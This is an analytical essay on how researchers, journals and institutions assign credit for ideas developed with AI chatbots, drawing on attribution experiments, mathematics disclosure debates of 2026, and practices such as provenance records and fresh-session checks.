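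Schuklenk (2026) argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that editors should not try to find out how a paper was produced. He has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, and some authors now send him two or three full-length manuscripts a week. He can't verify what they tell him about their use of AI, and he considers AI-text detectors unreliable. He thinks a journal needs only a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and references and accepts the consequences if they are false. In his view, committees that hire, promote or fund researchers can investigate who deserves credit if they care about it.

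This is probably right about accuracy. If the pharmacologist's blood data are sound, they are sound no matter who suggested looking at the liver. But readers have a reason besides credit to want to know where an idea came from, because agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence if they all took the idea from one chatbot. A guarantor can honestly vouch for every line of her paper without telling readers the idea's source.

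### Less credit, but the same blame

The pharmacologist is answerable for the whole paper, but she may not get full credit for it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that this follows from how we normally hold people responsible. People deserve blame for harm they cause through carelessness, which takes no effort, but to deserve credit for something good, they usually have to show effort or talent or make some sacrifice. Using a chatbot can reduce her effort, and with it her claim to credit, but she is still responsible for any harm her carelessness causes.

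In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested how using AI affects the credit or blame a writer receives. Their 1,802 participants, from Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, each read about Robin, who wrote a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin wrote the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

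The table shows how the ratings differed from those for writing without AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 (not significant) | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 (not significant) | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) |

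In all three countries, Robin lost credit for using a standard model, but blame didn't fall significantly in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. These results support the theory well, at least for a user who barely read the text. The pharmacologist spent a week checking her text, so she might lose less credit than Robin did.

The personalised model raises a problem for anyone who wants to assign credit by where ideas came from. Robin lost little credit for using it, apparently because people thought the output drew on Robin's own work. Yet the pharmacologist would find suggestions from an editing tool tuned to her papers the hardest to tell from her own thoughts.

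Later experiments suggest that blame can shift to the AI in some cases. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. Their ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's part grew. But the human also had less authority and less chance to intervene in the stories where AI played a larger part, so the result doesn't show that people excuse someone who was free to check the AI's work and didn't.

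*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presented 50 people with one harmful incident. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and its user's at 45. The experiment shows that people will blame a machine heavily even though no journal or court can hold it accountable. It had no version without AI, so it can't show whether using AI reduced the user's blame.

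Users may see things the other way round. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students with free access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. Prompting them to reflect on their use of ChatGPT reduced this bias. If researchers are like these students, the pharmacologist will probably remember a successful trial as her idea and a failed one as the chatbot's.

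### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who found it, so their arguments about AI have largely been about disclosure, credit and understanding rather than accuracy alone. Those arguments became urgent in 2026 because AI systems were solving famous problems.

About 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in autumn 2025 to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes the resulting Leiden Declaration, which, among other things, calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. Sloman also reports a worry that language models reproduce people's ideas without crediting them. Disclosing AI use can't fix this if the author doesn't know whose idea it was.

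In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) counted how many authors already disclose their use of AI. He checked every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026.

| What the paper stated about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
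| They used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If the statements are true, at least 35% of the papers involved AI in the mathematics. If all the authors who said nothing about AI had also used it, the figure would be 91%. The count can't narrow this range, because those authors may have used no AI or used it for most of the work. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low.

He also wrote to the 152 papers' authors. One replied that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. A statement that says only that AI was used would not show that the link came from AI, so De Bie recommends naming the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and whether it was used to explore, prove or review. Some authors refuse to name the model.

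In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) also wants authors to disclose what AI did, but thinks credit shouldn't depend on what they disclose. In every paper, Guo would give no credit for work that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organising a theory.

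The proposal has the advantage of treating honest and dishonest authors alike, because nobody gains credit by hiding their use of AI. But it is open to the same objections as any measure that compares people with a model. The standard changes whenever the tools improve, and people get no credit for an idea they reached alone if the tools can produce it too.

Guo's list of creditable work may also get shorter. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, notes that some mathematicians now value theory-building over problem-solving because AI is not yet good at building theories, and warns that this might soon change. Taking responsibility for the mathematics, which Guo also credits, may stay on the list longer than the other items, because AI systems lack the standing to take responsibility, and getting better at mathematics would not give them that standing.

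### What counts as borrowing?

Juhász was responding partly to a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had announced a solution, and some mathematicians were upset that the company had started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress. Others alleged failures to give credit and keep confidences. Juhász doesn't excuse any such conduct, but he argues that competition is a separate issue from credit and confidentiality.

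These complaints concern different kinds of influence. A competitor who hears a rumour that someone is close to a solution learns no part of the proof, but may decide that the problem is worth a large effort. The competitor may owe that person an acknowledgement, but that person did not originate the competitor's proof. An idea heard in confidence, however, may supply part of the proof itself.

Borrowing can also be unintentional. Juhász compares a mathematician who unconsciously plagiarizes an idea heard in conversation to a language model that has the conversation in its training data. He doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has denied it. But a researcher who takes an idea from a chatbot could be borrowing from someone the reply doesn't name and she can't identify. She could then truthfully disclose that the chatbot suggested the idea and still not credit the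 person who deserves it.

### Explaining the work on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, checks for understanding by requiring each 2027 submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. The reason, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

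A video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, but an author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. A short conversation with a reviewer would be a harder test, though it would take far more of reviewers' time. Neither would show who had the idea. The pharmacologist, for example, could explain the liver hypothesis perfectly on video because she has checked it against her data.

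### Two disclosures

Two announcements from November 2026 show how differently mathematicians can describe work with AI. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

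Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Khanna and his co-authors say where each part of the work came from. They claim to understand and stand behind the algorithm, but not to have thought of it. Alpöge's remark is about who was leading and when. It suggests that his decisions mattered most early on, but it doesn't show which ideas in the proof were his, because someone can guide an approach by proposing the central idea or by choosing among Claude's suggestions.

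The two disclosures also come from people with different incentives. Authors usually have a reason to play down AI's part, so an admission that it supplied the main ideas is fairly believable. Alpöge's employer makes Claude and benefits if Claude did a great deal. His account may still be true, but this conflict of interest supports De Bie's advice that authors should always disclose funding from AI companies or early access to their models.

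How much credit the spanning tree authors deserve depends on who is judging. Schuklenk would need only a person to vouch for the paper, and the authors have checked the proof. The STOC committee would want one of them to explain it. Guo would give them no credit for the main ideas, which an AI system produced, and might find little else to credit.

### A forum's rule

LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI, adopted a policy on AI-assisted writing in 2025 and has since updated it. The 2025 version let established users post AI-assisted text if they added significant value, checked every claim and vouched for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They could also put labelled AI text in a collapsed section, which was exempt from the quality standard as long as the post made sense without it.

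Users disagreed about what should count as adding value. Some argued that a long conversation with a chatbot is a substantial contribution, even if the chatbot writes the essay. Others replied that readers treat a post as a person's testimony, and want to see how the writer thinks and be able to ask her questions. For these users, it isn't enough that the writer read the chatbot's text and agreed with it.

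The second group has a good point about essays that report someone's experience or judgment, but that point matters less for a claim that readers can check. The time guideline doesn't settle the disagreement, because it measures effort. The pharmacologist would easily meet the guideline after a week with her data, and the liver explanation would still have come from the chatbot.

The table sets out what each institution or proposal would require of her or of any other researcher.

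| Institution or proposal | Question asked | Test used | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent office | Which person conceived the invention? | Whether she had a definite and permanent idea of the whole invention | The names on the application, and a detailed description if someone disputes them |
| US Copyright Office | Did a human being create the expression? | Whether a person controlled the words or images by more than prompting | Which parts the person made and which the AI made |
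| British copyright law on computer-generated works | Who is the author if a computer generated the work? | Who made the necessary arrangements | What each party did to bring the work about |
| Journals that follow the ICMJE | Who contributed enough and will answer for the paper? | The four authorship requirements | The authors' statements about their contributions |
| Schuklenk's proposal | Who will answer for the content? | Whether an identifiable person vouches for it | A named guarantor |
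| Guo's proposal | What did people add that AI could not? | What remains after subtracting what standard AI tools can reproduce | A comparison with current tools |
| STOC 2027 | Does an author understand the work? | Whether an author can explain it | A video |
| LessWrong's 2025 policy | Did a person add enough, and does she vouch for the post? | Significant added value and verified claims | The post itself and the writer's word |

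## What can a researcher do to keep track?

Journals learn about AI's part in a paper mainly from the author's statement. Zindulka and colleagues showed that memory is a poor basis for that statement, so a researcher who wants to report accurately has to collect better evidence while she works. Some of the practices below would give the pharmacologist such evidence, while others would mainly improve her thinking, which may matter more to her but doesn't help the journal.

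### Writing down one's own view first

The easiest practice is to write a dated note before opening the chat, listing every explanation the researcher has already considered and a rough probability for each. This takes a few minutes. If the pharmacologist's note includes "liver?", she had the idea before the chatbot mentioned it. If she wrote 70% for missed doses and a week later puts the liver at 90%, she can see how far her view has moved.

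She can't tell from the note what changed her mind, because her blood data might have done so without the chatbot. She also can't tell whether she would have thought of the liver herself the next morning. If she wrote only "not sure why", the note is of little use, since she would have to rely on memory for any half-formed ideas she left out.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to argue for claims such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use a language model from the start, and the other half came up with ideas alone before using it. Those who started alone rated their ownership of the result at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the others. They also gave themselves more credit and the AI less. They took about 12 minutes, while the others took just under 10.

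Their ideas also shared fewer words with the model's, scoring 0.65 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.90 for people who used the model from the start. That score rises with the number of AI ideas a person has seen, so part of the gap may be because the people who used the model from the start asked it for more ideas. The group with less overlap claimed more credit, as we'd expect if people's estimates of their own share were accurate, but Qin and colleagues didn't check whether they were.

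### Bringing the AI in late

A researcher can also work on a problem for a while before asking a chatbot about it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, tested the effect of timing on 247 people who proposed ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Everyone wrote for five to seven minutes, then refined or replaced their proposals in a second round of the same length.

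A control group of 50 had no help. The others saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start of either the first or the second round. Half of them saw the suggestions under the heading "AI-generated ideas" and half under "Ideas from others". Three experts then scored the final proposals for creativity on a seven-point scale. Software measured how far each proposal's meaning was from that of the AI's suggestions, with lower numbers for closer matches.

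Early suggestions produced the most creative proposals. The group that saw labelled suggestions early averaged 6.01, the control group averaged 4.94, and the late groups fell in between. The late groups improved most from one round to the next, by up to 0.88 points, compared with 0.17 for the early labelled group and 0.14 for the control group.

After the late groups saw the AI's suggestions, their ideas moved closer to them, and their distance from the suggestions fell by as much as 0.23. Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that late suggestions cause a "pivot" that encourages more divergent thinking, while early ones anchor people. The early labelled group ended at a distance of 0.59. The two labelled groups together averaged 0.61, so the late one must have ended at about 0.63, hardly further away. The control group ended at 0.84. The label made a larger difference than the timing,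 since people who saw unlabelled suggestions averaged 0.73.

So waiting did little to keep the AI's ideas out of the final proposals, at least when people knew where the suggestions came from. But the late groups had a first draft from before they saw any suggestions, which they could compare with the final version. That is the main benefit of waiting for someone who wants to keep track, and a good dated note provides much of it without the delay.

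The experiment also suggests that people have some sense of how much they were influenced. Participants who reported more influence wrote proposals closer to the AI's suggestions (r = −0.35), but this accounts for only about 12% of the variation in closeness. Labels increased both reported influence and closeness, so they may have produced part of the correlation. One participant was proud of the final concept but found it "hard to say how much was really me".

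Working alone first may be more valuable for training. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT freely, and some had to produce their own ideas before developing and evaluating them with ChatGPT. The students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative results. But on a later task without ChatGPT, the students who had started with their own ideas and then used ChatGPT did better than both other groups. They had also received guidance on how to use ChatGPT, so the order may not explain the whole benefit. A doctoral student might still accept a slightly worse proposal to have better ideas later.

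### Asking for questions instead of answers

The chatbot could also have asked the pharmacologist questions and left the explanations to her. *Partnering with Generative AI* tested this kind of help in a preregistered trial, meaning the researchers had published their hypotheses and methods in advance. They randomly assigned 486 adults in Britain to one of five conditions and asked them to find new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and lights.

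The control group had no AI. A second group could chat freely with GPT-4.1. People in the other three groups first wrote an idea of their own, and then received one of three kinds of help:

- In the question mode, the chatbot offered a fact or an analogy and asked how it might change the idea. After people had written two alternatives and chosen their favourite, it asked further questions to help them develop it.
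- In the suggestion mode, the chatbot offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one, but people wrote each new version themselves.
- In the model-led mode, the chatbot rewrote the idea, and people could edit the result.

In the trial, the question and suggestion modes count as human-led. Four experts from a car manufacturer rated the quality of the ideas. Software measured diversity as each idea's average distance in meaning from the others in its group.

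| Condition | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Felt ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model-led rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only questions and rewriting improved quality significantly compared with no AI. People who answered questions also felt more ownership than those whose ideas the chatbot rewrote, and their ideas were more varied. Suggestions had neither advantage, so it seems to matter that people have to supply the next idea themselves. But answering questions took about as much effort as working alone, and much more than letting the chatbot rewrite.

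The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because people in the model-led mode could use only ten words for their first idea, which may have reduced their sense of ownership. A second preregistered experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, gave everyone the same 15-word limit. Questions again led to a stronger sense of ownership than rewriting did. The results for diversity were less consistent. Suggestions now did well, and free chat produced ideas at least as varied as questions did.

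But feeling more ownership doesn't mean the AI had less influence. One participant in the question mode proposed using car cameras for video calls. The chatbot mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, and the participant then thought of using them to detect threats. A log would show that the participant was the first to state the threat-detection idea, although the chatbot's fact had led to it.

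Similarly, a question from the chatbot about whether her drug's blood levels fall equally fast by day and by night could have led the pharmacologist to think of the liver. Asking the chatbot for questions therefore gives her more practice in having ideas, but makes its influence harder to see.

Participants in the second experiment also rated who had done more of the creative thinking, from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 40 both for people whose idea the chatbot had rewritten in one step and for people who had received suggestions and written each version themselves. The first group may have been counting their original idea, for which they deserved credit. But in a sample of conversations from the first experiment, 90% of people in the model-led mode accepted the rewritten version without developing it further. People's sense of how much thinking they did is a poor guide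 to who developed the idea.

### Keeping a provenance record

A provenance record is a log, kept during the work, of who contributed what and when. It does not need to cover every message. The pharmacologist might have written the record below, which has separate entries for the two parts of her hypothesis.

| Field | The liver explanation | The night-shift trial |
|---|---|---|
| My view before | The drug works less well at night. I have no explanation yet | The liver probably clears the drug faster at night. I have no plan to test this further |
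| What the AI offered | Five explanations without evidence, the liver last (reply saved) | Nothing about shift workers |
| What I did | Checked all five against my trial data and kept the liver | Inferred that a reversed body clock should move the fast phase to the day, and designed a trial |
| Why | The data rule out the other four, and blood levels fall faster overnight | It tests whether the liver's pace follows the body clock |
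| What would have changed my mind | Lower peaks after evening doses, or an equally fast fall by day | A better way to separate the body clock from the time of day |

She should fill in the first field before the chat and the last one before she looks at the evidence. If she writes the whole record afterwards, it will depend on the memory it was supposed to replace.

The record answers some of the five questions about ownership better than others:

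| Question | What the record establishes |
|---|---|
| Who first produced the idea? | The chatbot stated the liver explanation first and she stated the trial first, provided that her first field is complete |
| How did the AI influence her? | She had no explanation before the chat and tested the ones on its list. What she would have thought without it remains unknown |
| Does the idea feel like hers? | Nothing, unless she adds a field for it |
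| Does she endorse it for reasons she can defend? | Yes, since she gave her reasons and the evidence that would have overturned them |
| Who deserves credit or blame? | Facts that a journal or employer can use, but the answer depends on their rules |

The last field may be the most useful, because it can expose gaps in the chatbot's list. If the pharmacologist asks what would make her give up the liver explanation, she might think of finding more of the unchanged drug in patients' urine overnight. That would point to the kidneys, which neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned. Writing reasons also helped students reject flawed suggestions in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. Cao's questions could help her fill in the "why" field.

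A record like this takes perhaps five or ten minutes per idea, which is too long for hundreds of small suggestions. It also works badly when contributions don't come in separate steps. *A Taxonomy of Human--MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation* (2026) sorted the ways 12 people developed product designs with AI. In about 35% of cases, the largest group, the lead passed back and forth between the person and the AI, and the design developed through many small changes. For work like that, a saved copy of the whole exchange is probably better than a summary, and she can fill in the five fields only for decisions that could change the result.

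### Software that marks the AI's part

Software can do some of this tracking automatically. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a text editor with GPT-4 beside it. When a writer pastes in text from the AI, HaLLMark colours it orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. If she rewrites that text, the colour disappears and HaLLMark counts the new words as hers. She can also mark a passage green by hand to show that the AI influenced it.

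Hoque and colleagues also tried to detect influence automatically, with a measure of word overlap and a classifier from OpenAI. They dropped both methods because the writing experts on their team found the results inconsistent and unreliable, so marking influence still depends on the writer's judgment.

In a study of HaLLMark, 13 creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story using the tool and 20 minutes on another using an ordinary editor with the same AI. Text copied from the AI made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others. The writers rated their comfort with publishing the stories under their own names at 4.9 out of 7 for the HaLLMark stories and 3.4 for the others, though the estimates are imprecise with so few people.

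The drop in copied text doesn't show that the writers used fewer AI ideas, since they asked for new content about equally often with both editors. One writer said the highlighting had encouraged them to modify the AI's text. A writer can remove all the orange by doing this and still keep every idea. HaLLMark would count the pharmacologist's description of the liver explanation as entirely her own text unless she marked it green. The saved prompts and replies are more useful to her than the percentages because they would still contain the chatbot's list.

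The system in *IdeationWeb* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) follows ideas instead of the text that HaLLMark follows. It displays them in something like a mind map, so that designers can see how they evolve over several rounds with an AI. A user study of the system found better collaboration and creativity. A map could show that the night-shift trial grew out of the liver explanation. But such systems often treat an idea as a single unit, and one box labelled "night-shift trial" wouldn't show that the trial was the pharmacologist's idea and the sampling schedule was the chatbot's.

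### One writer's tests

An essayist who uses AI extensively has published a policy with two tests for AI contributions. In the first, the essayist imagines that a person suggested the point in conversation yesterday, and asks whether it would still be compelling after the exact words were forgotten, and perhaps have been built on. In the second, the essayist rereads the draft and checks whether the passages with ideas from AI interrupt its flow.

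These tests take almost no effort, and they are good for deciding what to keep, because a point that only sounded impressive will probably fail. They are much worse for deciding what to disclose. The pharmacologist's liver explanation, for example, would pass easily. The writer has understood, reworded and built on any idea that passes, and people are especially likely to misremember such ideas as their own.

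The essayist also gives examples of what AI contributed. In one case, an AI questioned a line claiming that a personal change had involved no loss. The essayist realised there had been a loss and rewrote the section. The essayist could recall every example without rereading the essays, which the policy presents as a good sign. That may show how well the ideas were absorbed, but a list made from memory leaves out whatever the writer has forgotten.

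### Asking again in a fresh session

A researcher with no note or saved chat can still find out how readily a model produces the idea. The pharmacologist opens a new session with the chatbot's memory turned off and asks only why the drug might work less well at night, leaving out her data and any hint of the liver. She repeats this in, say, 20 separate sessions, preferably with the version of the model she originally used, and counts how often the liver explanation appears. She should decide beforehand whether a vague answer such as "metabolism changes at night" counts.

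Suppose the idea comes back in 18 sessions. This shows that the model readily produces it, but not that the researcher got it from the model. The count would be the same if she had written "liver?" in her notebook a month before the chat. Pharmacologists and language models have learned from much of the same literature, so they will often readily produce the same explanations.

An idea's return in a check like this can be weak evidence that it came from the chatbot. In an invented example, 90% of the ideas researchers take from chatbots come back, and so do 60% of the ideas they think of themselves. A return then multiplies the odds that the researcher took the idea from the chatbot by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the odds were even before the check, the probability rises from 50% to 60%.

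The result is also hard to interpret if the suggestion doesn't return. Even if the liver never appears in 20 sessions, the model might still suggest it in up to about 14% of sessions (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The original suggestion may also have depended on details that she typed during a long conversation and that the bare question leaves out.

The check is more useful for judging how much weight to give agreement. If the liver comes back 18 times out of 20, other laboratories that asked the same question have probably seen it too, so their agreement adds little. The check takes an hour at most. Earlier research cited in *Partnering with Generative AI* found that ideas from language models resemble one another more than ideas from a crowd of people do, so the same idea could plausibly come back often. That research doesn't test whether the check helps anyone identify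 the source of an idea.

### Rebuilding the argument without the AI

The last practice is to put the chat away for a week or more, then write out the whole argument again from the data. This separates the ideas the researcher can defend from those she only accepted. The pharmacologist could easily explain why the gut is not responsible, but when she tried to explain why the liver is, she might notice that she had never ruled out the kidneys.

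This could take half a day for a hypothesis, so she can't do it for every detail. It makes most sense for choices that could ruin the trial, such as when to take blood samples. The closest evidence comes from Wong and Qiu, where students who thought first did well without ChatGPT afterwards. However, those students were inventing something new rather than reconstructing an earlier argument.

Rebuilding an idea doesn't show who had it first and, like improving an idea, may make a researcher more likely to remember it as her own. She should therefore finish her provenance record before she starts rebuilding.

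### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments tested whether the practices help people attribute ideas accurately. The studies of early and late AI use measured creativity, overlap with the AI's ideas, and people's sense of ownership or influence. The trial of questions and rewriting measured quality, diversity, ownership and effort. Hoque and colleagues counted copied text and asked writers how they felt, but didn't check the passages marked green against any independent record of influence.

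The case for notes and records therefore rests mostly on logic rather than experiments. A dated note can prove that an idea came before the chat, and a saved reply can prove that the chatbot stated it. It is still uncertain whether busy researchers would keep complete enough records and consult them when they fill in a journal's form.

The memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues could be adapted to test whether keeping a record helps people remember which ideas were theirs. Researchers could ask some participants to write down their own ideas before using the chatbot and keep a short record of where later ideas came from, then let them consult it a week later. If participants still claimed many of the AI's ideas as their own, researchers could check the entries to see whether they had failed to record the source or had not looked it up.
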